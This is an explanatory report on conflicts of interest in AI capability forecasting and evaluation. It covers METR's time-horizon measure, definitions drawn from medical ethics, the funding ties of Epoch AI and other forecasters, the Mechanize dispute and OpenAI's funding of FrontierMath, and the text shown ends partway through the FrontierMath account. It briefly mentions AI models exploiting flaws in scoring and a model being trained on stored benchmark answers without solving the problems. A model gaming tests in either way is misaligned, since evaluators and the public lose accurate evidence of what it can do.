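# Conflicts of interest in AI capability forecasting and evaluation

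## What is an AI capability forecast, and when is an interest in it a conflict?

An AI capability forecast is a dated or quantified claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. For example, a forecaster might claim that an AI system will finish a month's worth of programming on its own by 2029, or put the chance of this at 40 per cent. Governments can use such claims to decide how soon to regulate and which risks to prepare for. Most forecasts start from a capability evaluation, a test of what an existing system can do. Many of the people who run the tests and make the forecasts work for AI companies (the developers of the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) or depend on those companies for money, access to models or a future job. Whether such a tie is a conflict of interest depends partly on what the term means and partly on how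 much the forecast relies on judgement.

### From a test to a date

The most common kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A model that solves 90 of a benchmark's 200 problems scores 45 per cent. Readers can use this score to rank the model against others, but they can learn little from it about what work the model could do. Once several models score near 100 per cent, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

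Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure with a more everyday meaning. Most of them work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. Their "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran each AI model about eight times on each task. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that simulates trades takes eight hours.

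Suppose a model nearly always manages the one-minute tasks, manages about half of those that take an hour, and almost never manages the eight-hour ones. Its time horizon is about one hour. To get an exact figure, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. If β is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, a task twice as long as the horizon has a 27 per cent chance of success and a task half as long has a 73 per cent chance.

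*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is therefore not the time an AI system can work unattended, though readers easily mistake it for that. An AI system also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

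Kwa and colleagues turned horizons into a forecast by plotting them against the models' release dates. They found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, then extended the line to 167 hours, or one working month, which is about when a new employee starts to be useful. A simple calculation can start from OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and had a horizon of 110 minutes. A working month is 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, those doublings take 3.7 years, until late 2028. The fitted line gives a later central date, mid-2029, because o3 is above the line. The paper's discussion gives an 80 per cent interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, though its introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end.

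A forecast can easily lose its caveats in the last step, from the paper to a policymaker. Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI systems will automate many month-long software tasks within five years *if* the results carry over to real software work. Their interval, mid-2028 to mid-2030, doesn't account for that condition or for future changes in the trend, which they say are the source of most of their uncertainty. An official who reads only those dates in a briefing sees a far more confident forecast than Kwa and colleagues made.

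### Where judgement enters

Some of the choices analysts make along this path move the date much more than others. The table lists several that Kwa and colleagues examined. The figure for visual computer use (working a screen by sight) comes from METR's (2026) note on the limits of the measure. The date shifts for success rate, working time and domain are calculated from the 207-day doubling time, assuming growth is equally fast in each case.

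| Choice | Measured difference | Shift in the one-month date |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | Horizon 4–6 times shorter | 14–18 months later |
| Time of a project's own maintainers instead of contractors | Contractors took 5–18 times as long | 16–28 months later |
| Visual computer use instead of software | Horizon 40–100 times shorter | 3 to nearly 4 years later |
| Trend of 2024–2025 instead of 2019–2025 | Faster doubling | Roughly 2 years earlier |
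| Statistical weighting of tasks | Little | Little |

Because the trend is exponential, an analyst who overstates every horizon tenfold brings the forecast date forward by less than two years. The choice of which period's trend to extrapolate shifts the date by about as much, and reasonable people differ on it. The recent trend may be the better guide to the near future, but Kwa and colleagues have low confidence in it because it rests on seven models.

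The effects of other choices are harder to estimate. METR's staff pick the software through which a model acts on its tasks. Reviewers decide whether the score from a flagged run is legitimate or the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR also has limited capacity, so it never measures some models. Measurements depend more on judgement as tasks get longer. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A forecast about month-long work therefore relies on the least well-measured part of the scale.

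Forecasters can also survey experts instead of extrapolating trends. The organiser asks specialists for a date or a probability and reports a summary, usually the median. The organiser decides who counts as a specialist, and therefore how many respondents work for AI companies. The wording of the question also matters, because the date when AI "can do the task" may be years before the date when it "does the task in most workplaces".

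A forecasting tournament adds a penalty for being wrong. Participants give probabilities on questions with a closing date, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster who gave 70 per cent loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Over many questions, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. The remaining discretion lies in choosing the questions and defining what counts as a "yes". The scoring is also a weak incentive on long-range questions, because a forecast about 2035 cannot be scored until then.

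Scenario models derive a date from assumptions about what causes progress to speed up or slow down. Kwa and colleagues suggest, for example, that automation of AI research could speed the trend up and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it. A scenario modeller estimates the size of such effects. If every doubling takes seven months, six doublings take 42 months. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, six take 33 months. If each later one takes 10% more, they take 54. There are seldom enough data to determine that percentage, so the modeller chooses it largely according to their own view of the future.

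### What makes an interest a conflict

The standard definitions come from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. Later guidance draws on the definition that Dennis Thompson, a Harvard scholar of political ethics, gave in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). As quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), it covers conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as the validity of research, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, emphasized risk. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such undue influence.

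The primary interest is the purpose of the professional work, which here is an accurate test result or an honest forecast. The secondary interest can be money, but the National Academies also list professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. These aims are mostly legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to count, though the National Academies committee did not think it more corrupting than the other interests. The conflict is a feature of the situation and exists whether or not anyone gives in to the secondary interest. *Bioethics for clinicians* (Lemmens and Singer, 1998) therefore sees nothing inherently unethical in having one.

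A conflict of interest differs from several things that people often allege along with it. Bias is a skew in the result, which may come from a conflict or from something else, and the person who has it may not know. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, a teaching text, describes how a financial stake can influence the selection of data and the choice of statistics without any intent. Honest error requires no stake. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published horizons, and a mistake of that kind is not evidence of a motive. Misconduct is an act, such as inventing data or selling a conclusion. Disagreement may involve none of these, since two analysts with nothing to gain can extend different stretches of the same trend and get forecast dates two years apart.

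The National Academies also distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two proper duties conflict. For example, an evaluator who finds that a model can help build a weapon has a duty to report the finding and a duty not to publish instructions. The choice is hard, but it isn't a conflict of interest because neither duty is a secondary interest.

Forecasters' financial interests matter because people often have to act on a forecast before anyone can know whether it is right. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, argues that most people affected by a professional decision cannot judge its validity, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage. Forecasts are an extreme case. Nobody can check a claim about 2029 against the facts until 2029, and a government that has to act on it in 2026 must rely on its confidence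 in the forecaster. People accused of a conflict often reply that critics should judge the work and leave the finances alone. This is partly possible when the data are open. METR, for example, publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can check parts of the calculation today. But a forecaster can have a conflict even if the forecast turns out to be right, just as a judge who owns shares in the winning company has a conflict even if the ruling is correct.

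Taken loosely, this definition would apply to almost everyone, so Thompson requires that past cases give reason to believe the risk is *substantial*, and treats conflicts as matters of degree. Severity depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. By these criteria, an analyst who picks the trend period for a government briefing has a more severe conflict than a technician who runs a fixed test, even if both have the same employer.

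### Independence, and four ties that limit it

Independence is the ability to choose questions and methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence from those who have a stake in the result. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, add two practical conditions: the ability to run and repeat the tests, and the means to sustain the work. By this standard, an evaluator can lack independence without having any conflict of interest. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since outsiders who are free of conflicts may have too little access to judge AI systems, and the companies that have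 the access lack credibility when judging their own.

Financial ties are the most familiar. They include fees, grants and free computing credits, and their terms matter as much as the amount. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider may withdraw them.

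An evaluator who takes no money from an AI company can still have a conflict of interest, because the company decides who may test its models before release and how deeply. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on researchers who depend on industry infrastructure and so feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

Shares and career prospects are personal stakes, and their benefits usually come in the future. A forecaster may own stock whose price depends on AI progress, or hope to be hired by the company being evaluated. An organisation's staff can have such stakes even when its own finances show no conflict.

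Shared belief is the most disputed of the four. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) counts political and ideological conflicts alongside financial ones and finds them harder to identify and contain. The Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest*, a US government teaching text, defines an interest broadly enough to include a commitment or a value. The case for counting shared belief is weaker on Thompson's account, because a conviction that powerful AI is close is first of all an opinion about what the forecaster is supposed to estimate, not a rival aim. It starts to work like a secondary interest once a person would lose standing, friends or donors by giving it up. The same applies to a sceptic whose reputation depends on progress being slow.

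### Three invented cases

An AI company that pays an evaluator a flat fee to test a model meets one of the minimum terms in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is that payment must not depend on the outcome. The same list includes a warning against significant commercial ties, and a flat fee can be one. A single contract worth 2 per cent of the evaluator's budget creates only a slight conflict. But if the contract is worth 60 per cent and comes up for renewal each year, the evaluator has a strong reason to keep the client content, even though no payment rewards a good score.

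*An evaluator takes no money but may lose access.* The evaluator would have nothing to report on a form that asks only about finances. But if its publications and grants depend on seeing new models early, the company controls access that is worth more to the evaluator than a modest fee. This is a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition, which counts professional advancement as a secondary interest, and it could easily be more severe than the one-off contract. A guaranteed period of access that the company cannot cut short would reduce the conflict. The company's need for the evaluator's good name would also reduce it, because cutting off a respected critic would hurt the company, but the evaluator can hardly count on that.

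A forecaster who holds shares in chip companies has a reason to favour early dates, because faster AI progress probably means more demand for chips. The purchase may well have followed from a sincere belief in fast progress, but the conflict remains because evidence of a slowdown is now also bad news about the forecaster's savings. How much this matters depends on the size of the holding relative to the person's income, how much of the forecast is judgement, and who acts on it. A few thousand dollars in a broad fund creates almost no conflict. Half of someone's savings in one chip maker is a serious conflict if that person sets the growth assumptions in a scenario model for a ministry. A bet against the same company would also be a serious conflict, but would give them a reason to favour later dates. A tournament prize for accuracy is also a financial interest, but it supports the primary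 interest because it rewards the forecaster for being right.

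## Who makes the forecasts, and what ties them to AI companies?

AI companies, charities, commercial testing firms and governments all produce capability forecasts or the measurements behind them. Nearly all of these producers have some tie to AI companies, often through a third party, such as a donor who owns shares. The table lists the main ones. Coefficient Giving, which appears twice, is a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

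| Producer | What it publishes | Main income | Access to AI models | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | R&D Automation Index: the share of its AI research that its own models lead | Customers and shareholders | Complete | Automated AI research is central to its business plan |
| OpenAI | Measures of how much research its models can do | Customers and investors | Complete | Sets public targets for the same abilities |
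| Epoch AI | Benchmarks, trend data, a capabilities index | Coefficient Giving; contracts, some with AI companies | Public models; some company commissions | Holds AI and semiconductor stocks |
| METR | Time horizons, risk assessments | Donations; a small EU contract | Access and free use from companies | Receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and dates | Donations | Needs none | Its leader used to work at OpenAI; it recommends policy |
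| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert surveys and tournaments | Grants, including over $11 million from Coefficient Giving | Needs none | Some of its experts work in the AI industry |
| Metaculus | Forecasts by a large online community | Grants and clients | Needs none | A company with a public purpose in its charter |
| Artificial Analysis | An index that combines several benchmarks | Commercial customers; no public ledger | Public models, some before release | Sells to the industry it ranks |
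| Arena | Rankings from users' votes | Investors and commercial customers; no public ledger | Public models, some before release | Sells to the industry it ranks |
| Vals AI | Benchmarks of professional work | Investors and commercial customers; no public ledger | Public models, some before release | Sells to the industry it ranks |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests of dangerous capabilities, a trends report | Public money | Some models before release, by agreement | Funds work by METR and Epoch AI |

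### Companies that measure themselves

An AI company can measure things that outsiders can't, because only it sees how its staff and models work together. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic defined what counts as leading and acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

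OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the date, and it will also be the first to announce whether it has succeeded.

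The commercial interest in such figures is large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reviewed the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He concluded that the company's core business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A rising automation index gives investors evidence that the plan is working.

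Anthropic also has reasons to keep the figure down, since a high one could prompt lawmakers to act. Shareholders can also sue a listed company over misleading statements. It is hard to say whether any distortion would raise or lower the figure. But the company has wide discretion over the index and a lot of money at stake, both of which make a conflict more severe by Thompson's criteria.

### Testers in business and in government

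Artificial Analysis, Arena and Vals AI are private companies. Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better and ranks the models by the votes. Vals AI tests models on work in fields such as law and finance. Artificial Analysis also compares models' speed and price.

None of the three testers publishes a list of its customers and what they pay. Some of the demand for such rankings comes from businesses choosing a model, which need accurate rankings. But AI companies, which want to rank high, also buy evaluations from commercial testers. How serious this conflict is depends on how much of a tester's income comes from AI companies, and outsiders can't work that out without the payment figures.

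AISI is publicly funded, so an AI company cannot cut its budget. But it needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release, and it belongs to a ministry that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. According to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, it also funded Epoch AI to find out why AI researchers' predictions about the automation of their own work differ so much, and how the researchers would test for such automation.

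METR names AISI among its funders too. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from staff of the leading ones, but it uses a lot of free computing from those companies. In 2025 METR was a client of Epoch AI, which helped it build a software engineering benchmark. If AISI, METR and Epoch AI all report the same trend, a minister has the judgement of three teams, but those teams have paid one another for work and may share some data and assumptions.

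### Epoch AI's ledger

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with dates and amounts, which is an unusually full disclosure for this field.

Coefficient Giving is by far Epoch AI's largest donor. It gave $1.96 million in 2022, $7.1 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024 and $8.6 million in 2025. In 2026 it gave $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and, in October, $22.7 million for general support. The nine grants total $47.8 million, about 96 per cent of the value of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. The October grant is almost half of that $47.8 million, though Epoch AI does not state how many years it covers.

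General support protects an organisation's independence better than funding for specific projects, because the donor doesn't choose the projects. The pressure comes at renewal, because Epoch AI has no second donor that could replace Coefficient Giving. Its staff know this even if no one at Coefficient Giving ever comments on a result.

The remaining 4 per cent comes from a few individuals and foundations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he funds, gave another $646,000 in 2026.

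Epoch AI also works for clients, including several of the companies whose models it ranks.

| Client | Work that Epoch AI lists |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing the FrontierMath benchmark (2024/25); an audit of its data and a verifier for its open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
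| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| Bridgewater's AIA Labs | Consultations (2025/26) |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI models (2025) |
| UK science ministry | Consultations (2024/25) |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Data on generations of AI chips (2025) |
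| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |

Epoch AI doesn't publish the value of this work and may leave out contracts under $30,000. It does say that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Readers can therefore see that Coefficient Giving matters more to Epoch AI than any client does, but they can't work out how much Epoch AI would lose if OpenAI stopped commissioning work. That amount matters because OpenAI became a client again in 2026, after its contract for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had led to a public dispute.

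Before taking on a client, Epoch AI considers six questions, including whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable and whether the work will be public. It makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients, and it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements. These terms protect what Epoch AI publishes, but they help less when a result stays private because the client wanted it to.

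Epoch AI also prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, because their feedback shows it which questions matter and its work then informs high-stakes decisions. But the organisations that make those decisions often have the most to gain from a particular answer.

Epoch AI has another financial interest, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It says that gains on these shares would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible insurance for a charity, since the shares will probably rise if AI advances quickly, when the public badly needs good data on AI, and lose value if progress stalls, when Epoch AI's work is less urgent.

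The shares also give Epoch AI a stake in what it forecasts, because it gains from news of fast AI progress and is one of the organisations that report such news. The incentive is probably weak. Suppose Epoch AI held $2 million of these shares, a figure invented for this example. A 25 per cent rise would earn it $500,000, about 2 per cent of Coefficient Giving's October grant, and a single Epoch AI report is unlikely to move a large chip maker's share price nearly that much.

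A more practical worry is that Epoch AI may learn about models through its contracts before the public does. On its funding page, Epoch AI doesn't disclose which shares it owns, how much they are worth or who decides when to sell them. The page also covers only the organisation's money, not what its staff own.

### Other forecasters with the same donor

Coefficient Giving also supports forecasters who work quite differently from Epoch AI, such as Metaculus, which runs a website where thousands of people forecast the answers to set questions. Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Gaia (2022) reported the platform's largest known grant, $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records a further $2.75 million.

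Open Philanthropy also gave Metaculus a $100,000 contract for work on forecasting the future of machine learning. In its note on the contract, Open Philanthropy explains that it typically doesn't publish pages for contracts. Adding up its published grants may therefore underestimate how much it has paid for forecasts. In another case, it paid a forecasting platform directly for work that a Berkeley academic had designed, so a search of its grants under the academic's name would find nothing.

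The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, and compares specialists' answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier tournaments. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records two grants from February 2025 totaling $10.08 million over three years. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.07 million over two years for a panel of AI experts who forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects.

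Coefficient Giving's published awards to Epoch AI, Metaculus and FRI total more than $67 million. Because the three organisations share a donor, it is worth checking whether they also share assumptions, but the donor has little direct control over the forecasts. Hundreds of forecasters on Metaculus and FRI's panel choose their own probabilities, and most of them receive nothing from Coefficient Giving that depends on the answer. A donor could have more influence on which questions the organisers ask. Coefficient Giving filed the grant for FRI's expert panel under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and a funder with that concern will naturally pay for more questions about dangerous capabilities than about beneficial uses such as helping small farms.

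The AI Futures Project is much smaller and relies far more on judgement. It became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake people within a few years. On its donation page, the group describes itself as a registered nonprofit. Its second major publication, *AI 2040*, proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

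The group therefore forecasts and campaigns at the same time, whereas Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations. An early date strengthens the case for a delay, so someone who wants the delay has a reason to believe the date. But the group could equally have studied the trends, found the early date convincing and then concluded that governments should act. Since it would publish the same things in either case, a reader has to judge the forecast by its assumptions. Donors probably add to the pressure, because many who give to such a group will already share its view that the world isn't ready.

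### What the donors own

A donor who owns shares in an AI company indirectly ties the organisations they fund to that company. If the company does well, the donor has more to give, and those organisations may receive more. Two donors matter most here because both invested early in Anthropic.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff of its own, and work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that most of their fortune comes from Facebook. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI models.

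According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's early funding round in 2021 through Open Philanthropy. NDTV Profit does not give the size of the stake or say who owns it now, and the kind of conflict depends on the owner. Moskovitz gains personally from a rise in Anthropic's share price if he holds the shares himself, but if a charity holds them, only the charity's budget depends on the company's value. Either way, Epoch AI's main donor has an interest in one of the companies that Epoch AI ranks against its competitors.

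Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2025). He had left Open Philanthropy before it made its 2025 grants to Epoch AI and FRI, so the relationship is weak evidence of a conflict of interest in those grants, but it shows how closely the funder and the company are connected.

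Much more is public about Tallinn's stake. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, reports that he invested $60 million over that round and the next, and still owned 1.15 per cent of the company after its private funding round of May 2026. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, his stake was worth about $21 billion, out of an estimated fortune of $22.4 billion. By 24 November the share price had fallen from $111.50 to below $83, which on the same figures reduced the value of his stake by more than $5 billion.

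The percentage comes from the press, not from a disclosure. NDTV Profit wrote at the time of the share sale that Tallinn's exact holding was not publicly known. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), in the Estonian business daily Äripäev, had said the same of his original stake and quoted him as saying that several later funding rounds had heavily diluted the share held by his investment company, Metaplanet. Anthropic has also barred some large shareholders from selling for up to a year. But even if Ámbito's figure is double the true one, most of Tallinn's wealth still depends on one AI company.

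Tallinn differs from the typical investor who promotes his own shares. He has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, and he co-founded two institutes that study such dangers. According to Ámbito, before he invested he asked Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei to seek offers from venture capital funds, because he wanted to take another investor's place so that his money would not speed up AI development. NDTV Profit cites a CNBC report that he did not expect to make a profit. He also donates to efforts to restrict AI, which could cost Anthropic money.

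Tallinn's financial interests and stated views conflict on policy, but both give him a reason to favour forecasts of fast progress. Such forecasts make Anthropic, in which he holds shares, look more valuable and make warnings about AI look more urgent. There is no evidence that he has asked Epoch AI for any particular finding, and his $1.2 million in direct and indirect gifts is about 2.5 per cent of its listed donations. His support matters more to smaller organisations for which his fund is a main source of income.

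These ties will probably grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the price of the share sale. That is 16 times the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has distributed in its history, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Semafor calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and reports that people expect it to be one of two main channels for the new money. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

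An organisation could then get most of its funding from Anthropic shares without signing a contract with Anthropic. Its staff would know that a damaging report on the company might upset their donors and lower the value of next year's grants. The donors may want honest measurement more than flattery, and people who give away most of their wealth have shown that they care about something besides the share price. But they would still have an interest in one company's success, and passing the money through Coefficient Giving would make that interest harder to see.

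This field has already lost one donor whose wealth came from a single business. Sam Bankman-Fried funded work on the dangers of AI, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed in 2022, its administrators sold the Anthropic stake for $884 million to repay customers, according to Fortune. Some charities had to return their grants, according to Transformer. A fall in Anthropic's valuation could reduce future donations, though it would not require anyone to return past ones. The recipients include people who forecast whether AI companies will keep growing.

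### Investors who buy forecasts, and forecasters who invest

Epoch AI's clients include two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. An AI company may want a good score, but an investor who buys research on AI trends wants accuracy, as does a tournament organiser who rewards the best forecast, because the investor can lose money if the research is too optimistic.

A conflict may still arise in two other ways. An investor who already owns AI shares benefits when other people read an optimistic forecast, even if that investor privately wants a sober one. Investors also want answers before everyone else, while Epoch AI's purpose is to inform the public. Epoch AI limits this problem by preferring projects with public outputs, but its ledger describes the work for Bridgewater only as "consultations".

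Some forecasters become investors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress in 2024 and then started an investment fund based on the same expectation. In January 2025 he gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. The fund suggests that he believes his forecast, since he would lose money if it were wrong. But he also gains when others come to agree with him, and a new benchmark might help persuade them. His gift could not determine how models would score, so any influence would most likely be on what Epoch AI chose to measure.

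Forecasters who used to work at AI companies may still own shares in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not cancel former employees' shares, so he could keep his.

His refusal is good evidence that money did not control what he said about OpenAI. It doesn't remove his financial interest, because any shares he kept would gain value from the fast progress he forecasts and lose value from the delay his group recommends. To weigh this interest, readers would need to know whether he still holds shares and how much they matter to him now. The same applies to any former employee who makes forecasts, including those whose past is less well known. Former employees are also among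 the few outsiders who know how an AI company works, so forecasting would lose a good deal of knowledge if all of them were excluded.

### The dispute over Mechanize

In April 2025, three people who had worked at Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to fully automate work. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train and test their models, so its founders went from measuring AI progress to selling tools that speed it up.

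The announcement angered many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy is one of the largest funders associated with the movement. Critics thought that a project meant to help the world prepare for AI had ended up advancing it, and that this had happened too often before. Some argued that founding such a company undermined the purpose of the earlier forecasting work, and that Epoch AI should have had clear expectations about what its staff might do next. They compared this to journalism, where people of all political views accept that they may not take bribes from those they cover.

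Defenders replied that Epoch AI had deliberately hired people with different opinions to guard against bias. A forecasting organisation that wants a range of views will employ some people who think automation is good for the world, and some of them may act on that belief. If it hired only people who expect powerful AI soon and fear it, its forecasts would lean towards early dates and high risk. A contract that forbade staff to found AI companies would be unenforceable in many places, and few people would sign it. Informal disapproval had not stopped the founders, and stronger disapproval might drive away anyone who disagreed with the majority.

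The critics' best answer is that an employer can welcome every opinion about when AI will arrive and still limit what its staff do with their position. This answer works for clear cases, such as an employee using a client's confidential data in a new business. It is much less clear how it applies to a researcher who takes only skill and a good reputation to a company building something that former colleagues think is dangerous. Even a limit on conduct could discourage applicants who don't share the fear behind it.

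Much of the quarrel was about whether faster automation is good, and people can disagree on that without a conflict of interest. If there was a conflict, it was in the months before the three left. A researcher who plans to sell training environments to AI companies has a reason to present automation as a large and attainable market, and to stay on good terms with future customers. How serious this was depends on when the founders began planning and which publications they worked on between then and leaving.

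In the same month, Erdil and Besiroglu were arguing that AI able to replace people across the economy was still decades away, much later than many of their critics expected. Investors would presumably have preferred earlier dates, so this forecast is some evidence that the prospect of a company didn't distort their timelines. It is weaker evidence about bias in the rest of their work, such as which capabilities they chose to measure or how large they thought the economic gains from automation would be.

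Epoch AI now says that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that it is neutral as an organization. It accepts that some of its projects may speed up AI and says it chooses them because they improve public understanding. It does not seem to have lost its main donor, Coefficient Giving, over the dispute, as Coefficient Giving's largest grant to Epoch AI came eighteen months after Mechanize launched.

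## What happened when OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark?

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch AI made this public only on the day OpenAI announced a record score on it. OpenAI also had most of the answers, which still affects how strong its own scores are as evidence.

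According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, consists of research-level problems. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns a number or a formula, and a computer compares this with the stored answer. This makes marking quick and objective, but a company that had the stored answers could train a model to repeat them without solving the problems.

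### From the commission to the apology

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

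Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before it launched the benchmark in November 2024, but the paper it published that month did not name OpenAI. Epoch AI received permission in time for 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved about 2 per cent at most. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support that day in a footnote to the fifth version of the paper. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

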